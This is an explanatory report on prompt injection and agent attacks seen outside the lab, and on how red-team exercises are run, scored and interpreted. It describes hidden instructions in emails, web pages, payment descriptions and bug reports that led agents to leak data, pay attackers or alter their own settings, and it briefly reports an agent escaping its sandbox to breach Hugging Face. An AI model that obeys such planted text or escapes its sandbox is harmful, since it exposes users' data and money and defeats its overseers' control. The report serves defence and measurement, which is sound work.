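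## Which attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Invariant Labs showed that tool poisoning works on products people use, but not that any criminal has tried it. Most of the evidence on language models is similarly limited. Researchers have broken many real products and reported how. People have also planted hostile material on the web and in software registries for AI systems to find. Far fewer attacks are known to have harmed a particular victim.

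### Researchers breaking real products

In 2025 the company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching their email and documents. An attacker could send someone an email containing hidden instructions. When that person later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with private files and leak data from them. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

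*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test for Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it would read the description and could then deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

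In July 2026, four research teams disclosed attacks on AI agents within about ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension could forge a user's click and start any of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The other extension must already be able to run a script on Claude's website, and by default the user still has to approve the task (The Hacker News, 2026). In May, Anthropic had limited outside extensions to these tasks to stop them from sending Claude arbitrary instructions. But the forged click still worked in July, more than six weeks after Anthropic received the report.

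A second attack targeted ChatGPT's tools for building agents. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) describes how a single phishing link could create an agent that the attacker controlled. The agent could use the victim's connections to other services without approval, and it checked the attacker's inbox every five minutes.

Both of these attacks relied on a website or extension accepting a forged action as the user's own, an old kind of web flaw. Neither needed a model to treat data as instructions, so they do not fit the claim by Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, that all four attacks got in through content the agent read.

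A flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, involved the model. Researchers at Intezer hid text one pixel high on a web page. When Kiro read the page, it rewrote its own settings and started an MCP server belonging to the attacker, which then ran with the developer's permissions. Amazon has fixed the flaw in a newer version.

According to Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, Zenity Labs demonstrated prompt injection in August 2026 against five AI browsing assistants, from Anthropic, Google, Perplexity, OpenAI and Microsoft, and some of the companies declined to patch their products. The attack on Claude in Chrome needed only one prepared email and a user who asked for a summary of the inbox. Notebookcheck reports that the researchers then copied the user's Gmail, gave themselves access to the whole Google Drive, and took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even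 in the mode where the assistant is supposed to ask before acting.

### Hostile web pages

Four companies published measurements of prompt injection in 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed pages that its own systems had detected. The security company Zscaler investigated two campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* covers the prompts that Check Point observed.

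| Source | What the researchers counted | Base | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April | Web pages with malicious instructions for AI systems | Monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Unit 42, spring | The apparent aims of instructions planted in web pages | The company's own detections, with no total | 28.6% sought irrelevant output and 14.2% sought to destroy data |
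| Zscaler, July | Campaigns aimed at AI agents | Websites that its researchers investigated | Two campaigns, one of them linked to ten code repositories |
| Check Point Research, July | Longer malicious prompts | Prompts the company observed, with no total in its summary | Up about fivefold from March to May, to almost 1% of prompts |

None of these figures is a count of successful attacks. Google's 32% rise is also hard to interpret without the number of pages, since a rise from 100 pages to 132 is the same percentage as one from 100,000 to 132,000.

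Google's researchers searched an archive of public web pages for common prompt injection phrases, had a model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of the phrases they found were in articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine attempts were pranks, requests not to copy the site, or efforts to get AI assistants to recommend a business. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. The archive leaves out most social media, and the search could not find attacks sent by email.

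Unit 42 describes 12 cases and sounds more alarmed. It rates an attack's severity by what the attacker seems to want, not by the chance of success, so a hidden web page comment instructing an AI to delete its database counts as critical. Its most serious example is a scam advertisement for "military glasses", on a page with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Someone clearly built that page to deceive a real system, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in use.

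Check Point's figure is indirect evidence of prompt injection through documents or web pages. The company counted longer malicious prompts, which it considers more typical of these attacks, but a user can also paste in a long jailbreak.

### How an attempt becomes a reported loss

One campaign that Zscaler reported used a website that posed as the documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text on the site said that AI agents had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them a way to pay. To test the site, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit, but the test used no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested.

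The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, and tried to get AI systems to treat the fake site as the real one. No model did so when the researchers also supplied the genuine site. Without it, GPT-5.4 treated the fake site as real in one test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another.

These results came from Zscaler's own sandbox, though Zscaler describes them as "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency wallet on the payment site had received some money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* notes that no payment matched the small amount the site requested. The site also asked human visitors to pay, so even a matching payment would not have shown that an agent was fooled.

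*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported Zscaler's findings as sandbox tests. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would include harm that Zscaler did not find.

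Adding up different companies' findings can also count the same attack twice. A site that tries to make agents buy running shoes is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's. Another security company, Forcepoint, found ten malicious texts on live websites, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Some of these may also be on the other lists.

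### Malicious tools and add-ons

Attackers have also put malicious tools for agents into public software registries. In September 2025, Koi Security reported a malicious MCP server on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. It imitated an email tool from the company Postmark. After 15 harmless versions, its maker added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to another address. Developers were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week.

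This is stronger evidence of harm than a hostile web page, because anyone who sent email through the altered version also sent a copy to the attacker. But Koi did not name any victims, and the attack did not involve fooling a model. The maker changed the tool's code but not its description, so pinning the description would not have detected the change.

Add-ons for agents have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can load "skills" from a registry called ClawHub. Koi examined 2,857 of these skills in early 2026 and judged 341 to be malicious. In most of the malicious ones, the attackers used a trick that long predates language models. They exploited users' trust in a new kind of software by telling them to install another program first, and that program stole passwords.

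### Harm to a known victim

Few public cases have both a named victim and a documented loss. In November 2024, somebody persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, identify this as the first real financial impact of prompt injection. However, it was not a theft, because Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages and the first to talk the agent into releasing the money would win it.

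A clearer case involves Cline, a coding agent whose makers used an AI model to sort bug reports. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack that model through the title of a bug report and then steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software. About a week later, an intruder used stolen credentials to publish an altered version, which people downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Khan said that the intruder had copied his published test of the attack. The altered version installed OpenClaw without permission. The damage was probably small because OpenClaw is not malware, but the intruder could have used the same access to distribute much more harmful software.

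If Anthropic's accusations of model extraction are correct, it is also a named victim, but nobody has reliably estimated its loss.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the people harmed are often outsiders. Check Point reports that most criminals prefer jailbroken commercial models to running their own, and that AI did hands-on work in a break-in at several Mexican government agencies. The agencies were the victims, and the AI was the intruders' tool. Adversa AI's list of incidents also includes a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by an OpenAI agent that had escaped from its sandbox.

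### When the model was not the weak point

Some of the most serious incidents at AI products have involved ordinary software flaws. In March 2026, the security company CodeWall reported that it had used SQL injection to break into Lilli, the AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. CodeWall said it could read tens of millions of chat messages. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, so an intruder could have changed the model's instructions without having to trick the model. McKinsey fixed the flaw and said it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data without permission.

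The previous August, criminals had stolen access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product for sales teams, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, including Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. No public case of prompt injection has caused confirmed harm on this scale, but the thieves used the tokens much as they would have used stolen passwords.

NIST's taxonomy would class both break-ins as ordinary intrusions and leave them out. A company with an AI assistant has to defend against such intrusions as well as attacks on the model, and headlines about a "hacked AI" rarely make clear which kind took place.

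### Why the public record is unreliable

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' products in its article before presenting its findings, and Blue41, the company behind the Bunq test, sells monitoring for AI agents. These companies have data that independent researchers lack, and many of their examples are easy to check. Their commercial interest is more likely to lead them to exaggerate an attack than to invent one, as when they call a crude comment on a web page a "critical" threat.

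Detection counts also include attempts that may have harmed nobody, because the filter blocked them or because they would have failed anyway. Flagging a prompt as malicious doesn't usually show whether it would have worked. The total depends on how many prompts the company examines and how its filter defines malicious, so it can rise when the company gains customers or improves its filter, even if attackers do nothing new. Reporting detections as a share of all prompts, as Check Point does, removes only part of this problem.

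Other biases make harm look rarer than it is. A successful prompt injection can leave a record that looks like an ordinary action by the user, so a company may never discover how its data got out. A company that does find out may choose not to disclose it. Filter logs also omit the attacks that the filters miss, which are the ones most likely to succeed.

The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. It is better evidence that criminals are not yet using prompt injection on a massive scale, because thousands of thefts from bank accounts or inboxes would be hard to keep secret.

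### Is prompt injection becoming a kind of malware?

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security expert Bruce Schneier, argue that "prompt injection" is now too narrow a name for these attacks. They propose "promptware", meaning a prompt that behaves like malware by exploiting an application's language model. They adapt the "kill chain", a model from conventional security that divides an attack into stages so that defenders can try to stop it at each one. The table applies their seven stages to the email assistant and shows how many of their 36 cases include each stage.

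| Stage | What happens in the email assistant | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's email enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The wording gets the model to do something its rules should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model look for useful files and tools | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain in the inbox or the assistant's memory and affect later sessions | 17 |
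| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The assistant sends the attack to colleagues or passes it to another application | 11 |
| Action on objective | The assistant sends private files to the attacker | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases has more than five. Brodt and colleagues find that attacks have become more elaborate over time. None of their three cases from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. Most of that increase came by 2024, and the share of cases with five stages rose only slightly afterwards, from 25% to 29%.

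The number of stages is also a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. Almost every case has initial access, privilege escalation and a final action, so three stages is close to the minimum. EchoLeak has a fourth because the malicious email stays in the inbox until Copilot retrieves it, which would be true of most attacks by email. Freysa had only three stages, but it is the only case in which the paper reports a sum of money taken.

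Nearly all the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend mainly reflects what researchers have achieved. Google's search of the web found much simpler attempts. If they worked, most would go straight from entering the model's input to a final action. The definition of promptware also excludes conventional software flaws, so it leaves out the break-in at McKinsey and the theft from Drift.

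The Cline incident, a month after the paper came out, fits the account better. If Khan is right, the intruder got in through a bug report, used the hijacked model to run code, stole credentials, and reached thousands of other computers through a software update. Only the first part of this attack depended on a language model. Brodt and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in demonstrations against Claude's computer-use tool and the coding agent Devin, where the researchers used ordinary malware once they could run code.

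The account is therefore more useful for planning a defence than for estimating how common attacks are. A developer who can't keep every malicious email out of the assistant's input may still be able to stop the assistant from saving a stranger's instructions in its memory or sending them to everyone in the address book.

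## How is a red-team exercise run, and what can it prove?

The firm behind the email assistant can find out how far an attack would get by staging one itself, in a red-team exercise.

### From permission to retest

The firm and the testers first agree which systems the testers may attack, which they must leave alone, and who can stop the exercise. The testers should use dummy accounts containing invented mail, because a successful attack on a live account would expose a real customer's messages. If another company supplies the model or the servers, the firm and the testers may also need its permission. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) advises firms to start with the applications that matter most to the business or handle sensitive data.

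Next, the testers write a threat model. In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published an account of testing more than 100 generative AI products. Its threat models include ordinary users who mean no harm but can trigger dangerous behaviour by accident. The first of the team's eight lessons is to consider what a product can do and where people will use it. An invented detail does little damage in a short story but could injure a patient if it appears in a summary of medical records.

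The firm also decides how much access to give. Testers with an ordinary customer account learn what an outsider could do. If they also have the system prompt, the source code or a copy of the model without its safeguards, they will probably find more weaknesses in the same time, including some an outsider could not reach. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* uses a bank to illustrate this choice. Lockpicks help a red team test the building's locks, but employees who notice them may become suspicious, which would spoil the team's attempt to talk its way in. If the team's tools do not match the bank's priorities, the exercise can give the bank a false sense of security.

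For the attack itself, OWASP recommends testing the model, the prompts and filters around it, the whole application, and the way people and other agents interact with it. Microsoft's experience shows why testers should look beyond the model. In one video-processing product, an outdated software component would have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file. Prompting the model would not have revealed this flaw. When Microsoft's red team attacked models, simple methods such as handwritten prompts often worked as well as attacks that used gradients. The team uses software to try large numbers of prompts, but relies on people for questions of judgement, such as whether a chatbot responds well to a user in distress.

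The testers should decide what counts as a success before they attack. Their report should give the exact input, the system version, the number of tries and the likely harm, and list any attacks they had no time to attempt. After the engineers fix a flaw, the testers repeat the attack with variations, because a new filter may block only the wording in the report. They also check that the assistant still does its job and has not begun to ignore harmless requests such as Anna's.

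Microsoft's team recommends several rounds of attack and repair, and concludes that securing an AI system is never finished. Repeated rounds can still make attacks more expensive, perhaps enough that most attackers give up.

### One name for three exercises

In computer security, a red-team exercise is different from a penetration test, and both differ from the prompting that AI companies often call red teaming.

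| Exercise | What the testers try to do | Do the defenders know? | What the firm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Find and exploit as many flaws as they can in an agreed part of the email service | Usually | Which flaws to fix |
| Security red team | Reach a goal, such as copying the director's mail, by any permitted route | Often not, although senior managers have agreed to it | Whether its staff can detect and stop an intruder |
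| Prompting a chatbot for bad answers | Get the assistant to write something its rules forbid | Often there is nobody to tell | Which requests get past the model's training and filters |

A security red team may work unannounced because it tests the people who watch the network as well as the network itself. If those people know an attack is coming on Tuesday, the exercise will reveal little about how they would respond to a real one.

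CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* argues against using one name for all of this. The paper followed a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by getting them to give a wrong answer to a maths problem. CSET reports that some experts consider such prompting closer to stress testing than to red teaming in the security sense. Using the term this way leaves out AI systems that do not take written prompts, and draws attention away from threats such as stolen models and poisoned data. A law that requires "red-teaming" without defining it would also let each company choose its own test.

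Official definitions still differ. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the practice as a third-party evaluation of safety and security, and treats it as part of software testing. Taken literally, this would exclude the work of Microsoft's own team. OWASP's definition doesn't require a third party, and it also covers gaps in performance. A buyer who hears that a product "has been red-teamed" therefore needs to ask who attacked it and how.

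### How scoring changes the result

Microsoft's team warns against confusing red teaming with benchmarking. A benchmark tests many models on the same fixed questions so that people can compare them, while a red team looks for new kinds of harm in a particular product. But testers often publish attack success rates, and readers compare those too.

Suppose testers try 10 scenarios against the email assistant, with 20 attempts at each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of scenarios with at least one success is 10% if all the successes came in one scenario, and 100% if there was one in each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published attack success rates usually give the share of goals that attackers reached, not the share of attempts that succeeded, and that papers often omit how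 many attempts were allowed for each goal.

One attack can look better than another because it gets more tries. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for a well-known gradient-based attack. But their method collected 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the other attack collected only one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%.

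Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much an attacker could achieve by repetition alone. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's apparent success can come from trying many times.

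Judges also make mistakes. A program can check reliably whether the email assistant sent a message to the attacker's address. Whether a piece of text is harmful takes judgement, and testers often leave that to another language model because people are slow and expensive. If the true success rate is *α* (alpha), the measured rate will on average be:

*measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)*

Here *t* is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two assistants. If the judge has *t* = 90% and *f* = 30% on the first assistant's answers, the attacks appear to succeed 60% of the time. If the same judge has *t* = 76% and *f* = 16% on the second assistant's answers, they appear to succeed 46% of the time. The second assistant looks safer, even though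 the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases. This can happen because a judge may misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's.

Even a perfect judge cannot make up for a badly chosen list of requests. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

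### One hundred tries at 1%

In the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries fail. With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, that is about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

This calculation assumes that no attempt affects another, which is false if the attacker learns from each failure or the firm closes the attacker's account after ten suspicious messages.

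It also assumes that every try has the same chance of success, although some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own probability of success, and treats tries as independent only once that probability is fixed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise treats the probability as unknown, and describes its spread with a statistical distribution. The three cases below show that the spread matters a great deal, even though the average success rate on a single try is 1% in each.

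| Chance of success on each try | Scenarios with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% in every scenario | 63% |
| 10% in one scenario out of 10, and zero in the rest | 10% |
| 100% in one scenario out of 100, and zero in the rest | 1% |

A firm that knows only the average can't tell which case it is in. Testers have to repeat each scenario many times and report its results separately to find out. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in a real model. When they made its responses more random, the average success rate on one try stayed at about 20% over most settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests now had a small chance of working.

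Testers can also count an attack as successful only if every try succeeds, as *The Great Pretender* does to measure how reliable an attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 10 independent tries, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all 10. The firm should normally care about the chance of at least one success, since a thief needs to steal the inbox only once. The chance of succeeding every time matters more to an attacker who gets only one try and wants to be sure it will work.

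### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether red teaming deserved the trust companies and governments placed in it. They reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON contest. The exercises and papers differed in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the testers attacked, who they were, what resources they had and what happened afterwards.

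These differences affected what the testers found. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. All six exercises found problems, but only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour. None led the company to withhold the model, and outsiders often could not tell whether the companies had fixed the problems.

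Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They feared that companies could use red teaming as a stamp of approval, announcing that they had tested a model and disclosing little else.

Their own evidence also supports red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They relied on public accounts, and acknowledged that companies may do better work in private. That no company withheld a model is also ambiguous, because a company that repairs a serious flaw has good reason to release the model. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) adds that red teaming only tries to measure security, and that people often mistake the measurement for an assurance. The charge of theatre is therefore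 much stronger against companies that advertise a test without publishing its limits than against the testing itself.

Guidance has since become more specific. Feffer and colleagues listed questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. OWASP's 2025 guide sets out steps from scope to retest, and calls for statistical thresholds because a model's output varies between runs. AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) provides sample documents for each stage. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, says the manual has eight phases and calls for testers to report false positives as well as success rates. For every confirmed attack, the manual also calls for a detection method and an automatic test that engineers can run on later versions.

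NIST (2025) combined red teaming with model testing and field testing in a pilot evaluation. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that OWASP has published criteria for choosing a vendor, since many buyers cannot tell whether a company will test their whole system or just run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

Developers may not disclose more about their red-team results even when guidance improves. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers. The review found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but anyone can check the documents.

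### What a failed search proves

If testers can make an email assistant forward private mail, and can reproduce the result, they have proved that the weakness exists, no matter how many other attacks failed. The result does not show how often real attackers would succeed, but it gives the firm something to fix.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Kaur considers a test with 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, in which the model never gives a harmful response. The highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with this result is the *p* that solves:

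*(1 − p)^520 = 5%*

If the true failure rate were above 0.57%, or about one in 174, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Such a result is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, at which the model would still have a 59% chance of passing. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. A service that handles a million such requests would have 1,000 failures at a rate of 0.1%.

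The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. The 0.57% limit does not apply to attacks unlike those in the test. Real attackers look for such attacks and, as NIST notes in support of red-teaming competitions, tailor them to the target.

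Human red-teamers also adapt, which makes their failed attempts harder to count. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one trial in Kaur's terms, because the messages are not independent. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different tester or at least nothing carried over from the first.

How much one failed campaign shows depends on how well the team can tell weak systems from strong ones. Suppose a team breaches 90% of badly flawed assistants and 10% of sound ones. If it fails against a new assistant, the odds that the assistant is badly flawed fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team instead breached 85% of sound assistants, the same failure would lower the odds by only a third. These numbers are illustrative, and in practice the rate for sound systems is especially hard to estimate.

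A firm can measure how often red teams find a real weakness by planting a known one in a copy of the email assistant and having independent teams test it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build reference models with known abilities, which could be used this way, but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, or at least a record of the testers' skill, access, time and methods, a reader cannot tell whether the red team found nothing because the assistant was secure or because the search was weak.

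## What have human red-teamers found?

In three published exercises, human red-teamers got every AI agent they attacked to do something it should not have done. The reported success rates range from 0.5% to 81%. Much of that gap is because the 81% is for one carefully prepared attack, while the lowest figures count every attempt, including clumsy ones.

| Exercise | Attackers | Targets | Main result |
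|---|---|---|---|
| US government hijacking tests, January 2025 | Specialists from the US and UK AI institutes | One model in four simulated settings | The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the best old one 11% |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 members of the public | 22 models, 44 target behaviours | About 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, published March 2026 | 464 members of the public | 13 models, 41 scenarios | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts |

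### From 11% to 81% against the same model

The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, ran the hijacking tests. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich that puts an agent in simulated settings for office work, travel, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an attacker uses an indirect prompt injection to try to divert the agent from the user's task to a harmful one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

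The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks its writers had seen. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know exactly what the user had asked for.

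The model was the same in both measurements, so a buyer who saw only the first would have badly underestimated its weakness. Static tests can still produce reassuring results. In a test described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), AgentDojo's default attack failed all 949 times against each of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3. Reflection AI states that the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

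CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty and in how much damage they would do. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both easy and serious. Getting it to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom note worked less often, but a firm could hardly ignore that risk.

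The exercise covered one model, which is now two years old, and used simulated tools. Its lasting result is how much difference a few skilled attackers made.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Two months later, the contest organiser Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models for prizes totalling $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute was the main sponsor, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 target behaviours of four kinds: leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful goal, producing prohibited content, and using a tool for a prohibited action. In one scenario, participants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. An AI system judged each submission first, and experts from the government institutes reviewed appeals.

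Participants succeeded against every model on every target behaviour. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B (Gray Swan, 2025). Overall, about 3.5% of attempts succeeded.

Zou and colleagues give a much higher average success rate of 12.7%, with 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Their average is probably higher because they divided successes by user sessions, whereas Gray Swan divided them by chats. Gray Swan also assigned different target behaviours to indirect and direct attacks, so some of the gap between those two rates could come from easier targets.

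The top five participants tied at 924 different successes each, probably because that was the maximum the scoring allowed. The top ten made up around 0.5% of participants but accounted for about 14% of all successes.

Zou and colleagues turned the best submissions into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and ran it on 19 models. One attack per target behaviour elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks per behaviour elicited nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Every attack had already beaten at least one model, so these rates apply to an attacker with a stock of proven methods, not to a typical attempt.

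Newer models resisted such attacks better, but repeated attempts still helped the attacker. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the success rate would be about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The shortfall after 100 attempts suggests that some targets remain difficult even after many attempts. The government tests had a similar shortfall, since 25 independent attempts, each with a 57% chance of success, would almost never all fail.

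### An attack that the user must not notice

Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a harder task, because they usually had to hide the attack from the user as well as hijack the agent. Dziemian and colleagues wrote 18 scenarios for tool-calling agents like the email assistant, 15 for coding agents, and eight for agents that operate a computer using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The success rates leave out four scenarios from an opening round.

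Participants wrote text for one fixed place in an email, file or web page and saw how the agent responded. If an attack looked promising, they submitted it to the two judges: the program that checked the agent's actions and the language model that scored its final reply. The language model gave a score from 0 to 10 on each of up to three criteria, always including concealment. The attack passed if every score was above 7.

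The researchers chose that threshold based on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. A stricter threshold would have produced lower success rates. Seven scenarios used only the program, so they did not test concealment. Two others used only the language model.

The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates at which agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge's check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. A user who reads an honest reply may be able to undo a change to the inbox but not a payment or a leak of private files, so the 16% figure is more relevant for irreversible harm.

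In the same data, Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37.

Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents (4.82%), followed by computer-use agents (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). The coding scenarios were the most realistic, because the researchers built them from records of real coding sessions. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios therefore resembled the models' safety training more closely. If so, the simulated scenarios may exaggerate how vulnerable agents are in ordinary work, although coding agents could also be harder to attack for other reasons.

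### Attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models, plus two others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker models too, but attacks that had worked on a weak model rarely worked on robust ones.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
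|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | more than 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The first row also shows that an attack does not always work twice on the same model, because the model's output varies between runs.

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack strong enough to overcome good safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weaker models can rely on simpler tricks that no longer work on better-trained models.

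Easier scenarios could explain part of the pattern. Only 44 attacks in the collection had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, and they came from a minority of the scenarios. If those scenarios were easier to attack on any model, the attacks would work well against all of them. But the same one-way tendency appeared in the 2025 challenge, with different models and scenarios, so easy scenarios are unlikely to explain all of it. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that challenge, Zou put the overall transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

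Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with hardly any changes. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models, all written by one participant. A company that blocks an attack in one product should check whether the same text works in its other products.

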